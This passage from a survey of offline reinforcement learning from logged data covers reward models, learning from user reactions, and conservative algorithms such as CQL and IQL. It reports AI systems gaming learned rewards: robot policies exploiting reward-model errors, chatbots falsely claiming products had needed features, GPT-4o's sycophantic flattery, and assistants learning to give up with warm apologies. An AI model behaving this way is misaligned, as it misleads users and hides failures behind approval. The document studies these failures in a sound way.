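
The final policies trained entirely offline. With familiar objects, the robot lifted the green block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%. With objects it had never seen, the figures were 50% and 40%. Each percentage comes from only ten starting positions. In a separate task, the robot lifted a cloth in 74% of 50 trials.

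Most of the benefit came from data collected for other purposes. When the team trained the lifting policy only on lifting episodes, with the same reward model, its success rate fell to zero in every condition. Removing only the random movements from the training data cut its success rate with unseen objects from 50% to 20%. A log of one agent's attempts at one task may be too narrow to learn from, even with good rewards.

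The first reward models also gave high scores to unwanted behaviour, errors that Cabi and colleagues call "delusions", and the policies exploited them. An annotator then sketched some of the episodes in which this happened, and the team retrained the reward model and the policy. A satisfactory reward model usually took two or three rounds. Each round required running the new policy on a real robot, so only the training was offline.

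To avoid needing new sketches for every task, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. They assumed that progress rises steadily from 0 to 1 in successful demonstrations. Failed attempts have no obvious scale, so the model only learns that they are worse than a success at the same task. The team also played parts of successful videos backwards to create examples of lost progress. In experiments that included offline learning, policies trained with this model succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

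### What happens outside the scored records

A reward model is least reliable where a new policy differs most from the scored examples. In the support assistant's log, 50% of requests succeeded when the assistant asked no question and 80% when it asked one. A straight line through these two points predicts 110% for two questions and 140% for three. A learner that relies on this line will ask as many questions as it can. *RENEW* describes the same problem in learned models of how the environment responds, where a planning policy finds and exploits the least reliable predictions.

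Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, derive a bound on the damage for a learner that lowers its reward estimates where it is uncertain. Under the assumption that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the gap between the best policy's return and the learned policy's return is at most

Γ + (2α / (1 − γ)) · √E[σ(s, a)²].

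The first term, Γ, depends on the log's coverage, and scoring cannot reduce it. In the second term, σ(s, a) is the reward model's uncertainty about action a in state s, α is a confidence factor, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the states and actions that the best policy would produce.

In the simplest case, each kind of situation and action has its own separate reward, and σ equals 1/√(1 + n) after n scored records of that kind. σ is therefore 1 with no scored records and 0.1 with 99. If the best policy spends 1% of its time on unscored kinds and the rest on kinds with 99 scores each, the square root is about 0.14. If it spends 20% of its time on unscored kinds, the square root more than triples, to about 0.46. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies this by a further factor of 10, because errors can add up over about ten decisions.

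### Which records are worth scoring?

The bound suggests scoring records where the reward model is uncertain and that a good policy is likely to reach. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) had already posed the problem of choosing which states to score on a limited budget. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva add a reward model that reuses every score. Since nobody knows the best policy in advance, their method, SURE, trains a provisional one and finds the records with the highest estimated value. It then prioritizes records with uncertain rewards from which the policy is likely to reach those high-value records, and repeats the process with the new scores.

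In a simulated maze with about two million states in the log, SURE needed scores for 0.20% of them to reach 95% of the return possible with every reward known, while random selection needed 2.25%. In a simulated running task, SURE needed 0.71% and random selection needed 7.06%. Choosing by uncertainty alone worked poorly in the mazes, where it used scores on places far from any good route.

These experiments used the simulators' exact rewards, whereas human scores are noisy and inconsistent. Targeted scores also make a poor test set, because they over-represent the kinds of cases the method selects for scoring. A team should keep a separate random sample to check whether the reward model is right on average.

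### One score for a whole episode

Many logs record only how an episode ended, such as whether a patient recovered or a customer's problem was solved. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes how much this hinders learning. In its basic setting, an episode has H steps with hidden rewards between 0 and 1, and a single label that on average equals the sum of those rewards. A learner can still learn about individual steps because different episodes combine different actions. If two groups of episodes differ only in the third step, and their average totals are 4.0 and 4.6, that step accounts for the 0.6 difference.

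Their algorithm, OPAC, searches for step rewards and value estimates that fit the labels but make the current policy look as poor as possible compared with the log. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values and repeats. This is a form of *pessimism*, since the policy gets credit only where the data clearly support it.

The guarantee requires that the algorithm can represent the true step rewards, that its value functions are flexible enough, and that the log covers what the best policy does. C measures this coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the best policy reaches a state and action at a given step to how often the logging policy does. Under these conditions, OPAC needs about H⁴C/ε² episodes of H steps each to come within ε of the best return, ignoring constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on the H⁴ in general. With a reward at every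 step, the lower limit grows as H³, so with ten steps, having only one label per episode can require about ten times as much data. Ren and Xie prove a similar guarantee for a log that only records which of two episodes a person preferred.

Learning can become impractical if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds. For example, a combination lock might have 20 switches, each with two positions. A log of random attempts would cover both positions of every switch, but only about one attempt in a million would open the lock, and all failures would look the same. If the log showed which switches were right, a single attempt would reveal the combination. For problems of this kind, Ren and Xie prove that getting within 1/8 of the best expected success rate can take at least 2^(H−2) episodes, where H is the number of steps. That is 262,144 episodes for 20 steps and about 268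 million for 30.

Most logged agents do much better than random guessing. If each of 20 steps goes right 95% of the time, about 36% of episodes succeed, and each success records a full sequence of actions that works. The exponential data requirement is a serious problem mainly for long tasks where the logging policy almost never succeeds.

Some methods divide credit for the final result among the actions without trying to recover the true step rewards. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) has a language model calculate the probability of each action it took, first with the original information and then with the final outcome added. Actions that become relatively more likely once the outcome is known get more of the credit. A small model trained this way completed 96.35% of simulated household tasks, 5.47 percentage points more than with an earlier method. The credit measures how relevant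 an action is to the outcome, not whether it caused the outcome. The model also trained on fresh attempts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a fixed log.

### Learning when to ask from experts' conversations

Sometimes the rest of a conversation shows what a good action would have been. In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this idea at Alibaba to train an assistant that asks about symptoms before recommending over-the-counter medicines. They trained it on 1,600 of the 2,000 conversations between pharmacists and patients in their public dataset.

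At each point in a conversation, a language model reads what came next and lists the important facts that the pharmacist went on to learn. If there are any, the right decision is to continue, and otherwise it is to stop. The assistant being trained then proposes its own decision and question for the same point. A question scores 1 if it precisely targets one of the listed facts, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Apart from a term for format and length, the total reward is

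R = S · (1 + βQ),

where S is 1 if the decision to continue or stop is right and 0 if not, Q is the question's score, and β sets how much the question counts. A good question at the wrong time therefore earns nothing. The method needs no simulated patient, because it scores each proposal against the real conversation and never has to guess the patient's reply.

In the offline test, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's questions that were precisely targeted rose from 13% to 41%. When the pharmacist had nothing more to learn, the model stopped correctly 93% of the time, up from 16%. The same model trained to copy the pharmacists' next message reached 8% on targeted questions and 74% on stopping. Another language model, calibrated on a small set of human judgements, did the grading in both training and testing. The gains therefore show closer agreement with the pharmacists' strategy according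 to the grading model's scoring, and may not mean better advice.

Wei and colleagues also deployed a larger model, trained on over 100 times as much data, in a live service. In a four-week A/B test, the model collected complete information in 93% of conversations, and 88% of its questions were rated good. Its conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as those of a human service. The human rate came from historical data, not the test's control group, so differences between the users or the periods may explain part of the gap. A higher purchase rate also doesn't show that patients got the right medicine.

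The method assumes that the logged experts knew what to ask and when to stop. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their model picked up the experts' habits, including a preference for short conversations of three to five turns. If a pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, the rest of the conversation contains no information about them, so the reward favours the same omission. The researchers suggest penalising the model for omitting critical safety questions, even where the experts did so.

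This assumption is harder to defend when the agent wrote the log itself, because an earlier version of the assistant takes the pharmacist's place. If that version always stopped after one question, the rest of each conversation contains no evidence that a second would have helped, and training on the reward leads the new version to stop there too. Keeping only the successful conversations removes some bad examples but doesn't show what the unasked questions would have revealed.

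## Reading rewards from users' reactions

An assistant's log can't show what the assistant failed to ask, but it does contain the users' replies. A user who types "no, the other account" has judged the previous answer without being asked for a rating. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% restated a request with a correction or more detail, 4.8% repeated the request with nothing added, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

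The simplest way to turn such reactions into rewards is to give each a number, for example 1 for thanks, 0 for a neutral reply and a negative value for a complaint. If users rate too few answers, a reward model can supply the missing ratings. A team can also use what the user said, for instance by rewriting the answer to address a complaint and training the model to prefer the new version.

Reading rewards from users' reactions works only under two conditions. First, the user must be able to see whether the action succeeded. A customer may thank the assistant for a refund without knowing that it entered the wrong amount. Second, the rule or model that interprets the reaction must not count politeness as success, since "thanks anyway" usually follows a failure.

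### A game in which users saw every mistake

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with paid participants in a setting that met both conditions. A person and a model saw the same ten tangrams, abstract figures built from simple shapes, in different orders. The person knew which three to five figures were the targets and described them, and the model selected or deselected figures. They won if the model selected exactly the targets within 20 turns. People naturally reacted to the model's choices with "good", "try again" or a new description.

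Chen and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on only 25 games between people, then deployed and retrained it over six rounds of about 330 games each. After each round, the original version of the model classified each reaction in the follow-up messages as positive or negative, without access to the targets. Chen and colleagues reasoned that approval and frustration sound much the same in any task, so a model can recognize them even in a task it does badly. Human annotators checked a sample and found that over 90% of the reactions it classified as positive were positive or neutral.

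The share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, with a plateau in the fourth and fifth rounds. Pairs of people won every game. To test whether the gain came from players learning to give clearer descriptions, the team redeployed the initial model in the last round. It won 33% of its games, which rules out that explanation.

The best version trained only on actions that got positive reactions. Other versions also trained on actions that got negative reactions, with a reward of −0.1 multiplied by the importance weight, which the team could calculate because it had logged the propensities. These versions did worse, probably because a negative reward rules out one action without showing which of the many others is right. Chen and colleagues warn that their model specialized in the game and probably lost some of its other abilities.

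### How accepted failures can multiply

Outside such a game, misread reactions are probably more common. Suppose a *judge* (whatever selects the attempts the model trains on) accepts 95% of successes and 20% of failures.

| True success rate | Accepted successes per 1,000 attempts | Accepted failures per 1,000 attempts | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 570 | 80 | 12% |
| 30% | 285 | 140 | 33% |
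| 10% | 95 | 180 | 65% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, so the lessons get worse only because there are more failures to misread. If bad lessons lower the success rate from 30% to 10%, the share of failures in the next set of lessons doubles, which can lower the success rate further.

This spiral occurs only if failures are easier to copy than successes, or if some kind of failure is unusually likely to be accepted. A model that copied all its lessons equally well would go from 30% successes to 67%, the share of successes among its lessons, and improve again in the next round.

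Suppose the support assistant gives up in 10% of conversations with a warm apology, and the judge accepts 60% of these because the users say thanks. In the other conversations it makes a real attempt, which succeeds 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 42.5% of these attempts. If the next version copies the accepted conversations in proportion, it will give up about 14% of the time. After ten such rounds, the assistant will give up 78% of the time, and its success rate across all conversations will have fallen from 27% to about 7%, assuming its real attempts get no better.

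### Nightly training over 127 simulated lives

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) followed small language models through weeks of such updates. In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters did 30 tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study included 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, lasting up to a year. All the users were simulated.

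In the first comparison, each judge had five 14-day lives, one of which crashed early. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the model's purchases match the requests in 50 tasks it never trained on. The score was about 13 before training.

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The type of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
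| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| The model itself, with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| None (no training) | | 14 |

Models that judged themselves did well at first. Those that did so without the user's words averaged 55 on day 7, then lost most of the gain. More time did not help in a separate set of year-long lives, where models that judged themselves with the user's words were back at their starting level by day 14 and averaged 5 at the end. A single life trained on true outcomes finished the year at 61.

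Kongsilp then used a separate classifier to judge the model from only the request and the user's reaction. The classifier stayed fixed during a life, so the model could not influence how it was judged. This worked fairly well with simulated users who said "perfect" only when the purchase was right. The average on day 14 was 40, compared with 16 for self-judging with feedback.

The next simulated users behaved more like people. Some gave up but thanked the assistant warmly for trying. A second version of the classifier, trained on a wider range of reactions, often classified their thanks as approval, and three of its five lives fell to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night. Each of those three had learned from one to three such exchanges. The other two lives reached 55 and 57.

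A further version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it labelled 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up. However, its labelling instructions included an example almost identical to one of the give-ups that led to the earlier collapses, so the same users did not provide an independent test.

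The four surviving lives then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, because clear approval was rare. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline, and suggests testing this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

Across 97 lives, the rank correlation between the share of failures among the lessons and the score on day 14 was −0.81. This probably overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost only failures. Leaving out the lives trained on true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61. Comparing lives by what they learned on the first night is fairer, because they all start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a separate classifier, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended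 between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned from anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other systems. In WebShop, the models learned little beyond completing a purchase. They bought something in 19% of tasks before training, in 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, and in 4% after a collapse. Giving up is an easy habit to copy, and subtler skills may not disappear so quickly. Larger models may also judge their own work better. Finally, with every judge except the true outcome, the model could also retry failed purchases and train on the successful retries, so the judges' accuracy may not explain the whole gap in their results.

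### When the user cannot see the result

In WebShop, the simulated users always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which success depends on a database that the simulated customer can't see. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all upcoming flights, then thanked it and said that was everything, although the agent had not completed the task. The classifier correctly recognized such thanks as satisfaction, so 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

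A more accurate classifier could not have fixed this, because the customers meant what they said. In airline tasks before any training, the classifier found approval after 30% of failures but only 6% of successes. This may be partly because some of these tasks call for a refusal.

Thirty days of training on customers' reactions lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so the failures that customers thanked the model for explain only part of the drop. About three quarters of the true-outcome lessons came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at other kinds. The judge's effect is clearest in the airline tasks, where the success rate ended at 35% after training on true outcomes and at 2% after training on reactions. Each of these rates is an average over only three lives.

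If users can't judge a result yet, one can ask them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that give advice, for example on which of three televisions to buy. Only the chatbot has access to the products' features. When it trained on ratings given right after the conversation, it learned to raise false hopes. In one case it said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

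Their alternative is *hindsight simulation*. A language model plays the customer, decides what to buy, and rates the conversation only after being shown a simulated result, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution. An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes about the product, which the chatbot can change by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't change the simulated result, so the chatbot gains nothing from it.

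To compare the two methods, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people, who each rated one of the two chatbots before and after learning whether their chosen product met their needs. Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Training method | Rating before the result (1–5) | Rating after the result (1–5) | Utility | Regret rate |
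|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have found the two chatbots equally good. But hindsight was easy to provide in the study because the purchases were imaginary and a product's suitability depended only on a stated requirement. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would be harder to simulate. A team with a real log may be able to wait for the consequences instead. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. People don't do these things out of politeness, but the signal can take a long time to arrive.

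### Training on approval

Praise is a biased reward even when users can see exactly what they got. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined WildChat and a second collection of conversations, whose users mainly wanted to test models. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read examples and found that users tend to praise a model for fulfilling an inappropriate request instead of refusing it. A model trained on this praise would learn to refuse less often.

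Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a reward based on approval in Meta's AI chatbot. Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand, and the team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. The model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, but none of those versions had been trained to raise the score.

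They then trained two versions of the chatbot on predicted hearts as well as rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a different weight on the hearts in each. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and reduced the helpfulness score by about 4%. The higher weight raised the rate of hearts by 28% and reduced the helpfulness score by about 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful, and with the higher weight it sometimes said goodbye for no reason, even several times in a row. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

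Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, so their logs would contain fewer answers to such questions. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting such behaviour. It published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so how much the ratings contributed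 is unknown.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on April 25 and began a full rollback three days later. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

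OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

### What users' corrections add

The evidence is more favourable when a reaction contains information that the model lacked. Kongsilp also cites a study of machine translation in which users' implicit signals were more useful than their star ratings.

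Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured directly how much corrections help. They had a model improve answers that users had complained about, with or without seeing the complaint. In real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. A language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with human ones. The results are more reliable for answers where the researchers had inserted known errors. There, the complaint raised the larger model's rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

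They also argue that the usual evaluations miss this benefit. When only the revision based on the real user's complaint fixed the problem, a language model comparing the two revisions preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A team that relies on such comparisons may therefore discard useful feedback. Some feedback does need filtering, though, because only about half of the complaints applied to everyone who might ask the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model shouldn't learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

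Training on better revisions does not always produce a better model. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten, with or without seeing the user's complaint. With WildChat data, letting GPT-4o-mini see the complaints raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered its score on longer, more complex tasks from 28 to 23. One possible explanation, they suggest, is that the model learned to guess at unstated wishes, which does not help when the instructions are already clear.

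Jin and colleagues got larger gains with a similar method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer rewritten answers to the originals, then had another language model compare its answers with ChatGPT's from the user's point of view. Its win rate rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. But the win rate also reached 46.3% when the rewrites ignored the original answer and the user's complaint, so most of the gain did not depend on the feedback. Without a reward model to filter out poor rewrites and low-quality prompts, the method gained only 2.5 points.

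Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up message without rewriting the answer. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. The training signal for a token is

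A = log [ π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation) ],

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier tokens of the answer. If the complaint lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, A is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. A token that becomes more likely gets a positive signal. One complaint can therefore discourage the unwanted words and leave the "yes" in place.

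Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations brought mostly modest gains. An 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its scores on the other benchmarks also improved. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on one benchmark and lost 1.2 on a set of difficult prompts. The logged answers came from older OpenAI models, and the log has no propensities, so Kleine Buening and colleagues could not correct for the difference between those models and their own, which they acknowledge biases the training objective.

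Such methods may also change the feedback they learn from. Jin and colleagues expect people to correct a model more often once they know that it learns from their corrections. If so, a model trained on today's logs to infer rewards from users' reactions will be used on people who react differently.

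## Training a policy that the log can support

Even with accurate rewards, training can produce a policy that performs worse than the one that generated the log. This usually happens because the log has too few records of some actions to correct overestimates of their value, so the trained policy favors those actions.

### Why the maximum picks the wrong action

Many algorithms learn an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the classic method, goes through the log repeatedly. For a row with state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, it makes the update

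Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where η is a step size between 0 and 1, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. Each estimate therefore rests partly on other estimates, a practice known as *bootstrapping*.

Suppose the support assistant can take three actions in a certain state, and the log holds 1,000 records of that state. The conversation ends after this choice, so the estimated value of each action is its success rate in the log.

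| Action | Records | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 900 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Ask a question | 98 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Suggest reinstalling | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The maximum is 1.00, which comes from two attempts that both happened to succeed. A policy that follows these estimates will always suggest reinstalling and resolve 40% of requests, while the old policy resolved about 51%. The error also spreads to earlier decisions. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to this state gets a value of 0.90 instead of 0.54, so the learner will steer conversations towards this state.

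Taking a maximum causes overestimates even when the individual estimates are right on average. Suppose three actions are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The largest estimate is 0.6 unless all three are too low, so it averages 0.575, which is 0.075 too high. If the same bias enters at every step, it adds up to 0.75 when γ = 0.9.

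Live interaction tends to correct such errors. An agent that overestimates how often reinstalling works will suggest it and see the results. If two of the next five attempts succeed, the estimate falls to 4/7, or about 0.57, and the agent then prefers to ask a question. With a fixed log, the learner sees only the original two successes, however long it trains.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem *extrapolation error*. It is worse with neural networks, which generalize from recorded actions and so assign values even to actions with no records. The researchers trained agents offline to control a simulated hopping robot, using three kinds of data: a varied log with many random actions, an expert's log, and the records another agent was learning from at the same time. In all three cases, the offline agent did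 much worse than the agent that collected the data. With the expert's log, it soon learned to take actions the expert never would. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar failures on Atari games, where the algorithms of the time did worse than the single policy that produced their data.

### Two agents learning from the same records

In a 1963 experiment, Held and Hein coupled two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran a similar test on software agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An *active* agent plays an Atari game and learns from its own play. A *passive* agent trains on the same records in the same order but has no influence on the game. Their networks differ only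 in their random starting weights.

Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active agent. Halfway through training, the two preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Their value estimates tended to match for the actions the active agent usually took, but differ for other actions. In about 12 games, the passive agent also strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

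A second version, the *forked* experiment, is closer to what a product team does when it retrains its current model. The researchers trained an agent and copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting records. Although the copy started with a good policy and learned from that policy's own data, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy trained instead on a fixed set of records from many recent versions of the agent, it declined more slowly but in much the same way.

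Ostrovski and colleagues then tested three possible causes. To test bootstrapping, they gave the passive agent training targets from the active agent's estimates. This stopped it from overestimating values relative to its twin, but most of the performance gap remained. Forked agents also collapsed when they learned to predict the old policy's returns without taking any maximum during training. Their predictions were accurate for common actions but poor for rare ones, so an agent that picks the action with the highest prediction during play will sometimes pick one it has overestimated. Bootstrapping therefore worsens the problem but isn't its root cause.

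Changes to the data had a clearer effect. When the active agent took more random actions, the passive agent did better relative to it. Randomness in the game made no substantial difference, since it added no new choices to the data. A larger store of past records helped the passive agent somewhat, but mostly delayed its decline.

In small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap and deeper ones tended to increase it. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training did not explain the gap. The passive agent performed as well as the active agent when they shared the first four of their five layers. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from combining narrow data with a flexible network that generalizes wrongly to rare actions.

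The most useful result for practice is that the gap shrank greatly when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when the share was 50%.

These agents had no protection against errors on rare actions. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that training on almost any fixed dataset eventually becomes unstable without strong constraints or built-in assumptions. The main offline algorithms add such constraints in three ways.

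### Staying near the logged actions

The most direct remedy is to limit which actions the learner may consider. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which keeps the earlier update but takes the maximum only over actions logged in state s′. They prove that it finds the best policy that uses only logged actions, and that this policy is at least as good as the logging policy from any logged state. The log must consist of complete episodes, and each action must always have the same result in a given state, but the log doesn't have to contain every action.

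Most products don't meet the last condition. In the support example, reinstalling appears in the log, so the restriction would exclude nothing, and the policy would still choose reinstalling because of its two lucky records. Other versions therefore also exclude actions that are rare or that the logging policy was unlikely to choose. A team that recorded its propensities can apply such a rule directly. Otherwise, it must estimate the logging policy, which is difficult when the log comes from an unknown mixture of past policies. *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation* (Xiao and Wang, 2021) describes such logs as typical of recommender systems.

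For actions on a numerical scale, such as the force a robot applies, a softer constraint is possible. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy π to maximize the average over the log of

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term rewards a high estimated value, the second penalizes distance from the logged action a, and λ sets the balance. If the estimated value rises by 1 for each unit of force and λ is 2, the best choice is one unit above the logged force, even if the estimates continue to rise beyond that point. This method, TD3+BC, changes one line of an existing algorithm. It matched the best offline methods of its time on a standard set of simulated robot tasks and took less than half as long to run.

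Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline method they tested, including their own, produced unreliable policies. A policy with a good average score could still do badly in some episodes, and the results depended on exactly when training stopped. A team training online can notice a bad version and keep training or go back to an earlier one, but a team with only a log may not discover the problem until it deploys the policy.

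### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and lower its value estimates instead. This is a form of pessimism. Their method, CQL, chooses Q to minimize

α · E[ log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ].

Both averages are over the log. The second term is the ordinary Q-learning error, with r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) as the target. In the first term, the sum runs over all actions a′, and its logarithm acts as a smooth version of the maximum. Minimizing this term lowers high values in general and raises the values of actions that the log contains. The number α sets the strength of this penalty.

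Applied to the support example, this formula gives the following values.

| Action | Records | True value | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 900 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Ask a question | 98 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Suggest reinstalling | 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | −0.07 | −1.71 |

With no penalty, the learner picks the worst action. With a small penalty, it picks the best one, which is asking. With a larger penalty, it goes back to answering directly because the old policy usually did that. The right penalty weight α depends on the log and can't be determined from the training error alone.

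Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training, the policy's estimated value, averaged over its actions, is no higher than its true value. The estimate for a single action can still be too high. With α = 0.1, for example, the value of answering directly is overestimated at 0.55, but a policy that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp Q has an estimated value of 0.31, below its true value of about 0.54. For simplicity, Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has some chance of appearing in each logged state. The required α shrinks as the log grows.

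They also prove that, with high probability, the new policy's true value is at least the logging policy's value minus a margin. The margin grows when states have few records or when the new policy differs greatly from the logging policy. It shrinks by the amount of improvement estimated from the log, so with enough data the result can guarantee that the new policy is better than the logging policy.

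### Implicit Q-learning

A third approach never asks for the value of an unlogged action during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, add a separate estimate V(s) of how good a state is. Their method, IQL, fits V(s) to the values of the logged actions by minimizing the average of

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))²,

where the weight w is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is the ordinary average. A higher τ gives more weight to the better actions and moves V(s) towards the best of them. IQL then trains Q(s, a) to match r + γ · V(s′), so V(s′) takes the place of the maximum in the Q-learning update.

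In the support example, V(s) is 0.52 for τ = 0.5 and 0.55 for τ = 0.9. The two lucky records barely affect either value because there are so few. But as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches 1.00 and the original problem returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise between using the best logged actions and avoiding noise.

IQL trains a policy to imitate the log but multiplies each record's weight by exp(β · [Q(s, a) − V(s)]), which favours actions valued above V(s). With τ = 0.9 and β = 3, the new policy asks questions roughly 12% of the time, compared with 9.8% in the log. It improves on the old policy but stays close to it. With β = 10, it would ask 14% of the time but also suggest reinstalling 20% of the time, so IQL can still give too much weight to records with lucky outcomes if β is too high.

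Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions the logging policy might take. This result applies to the ideal solution, so a policy trained on a limited log may not beat the logging policy.

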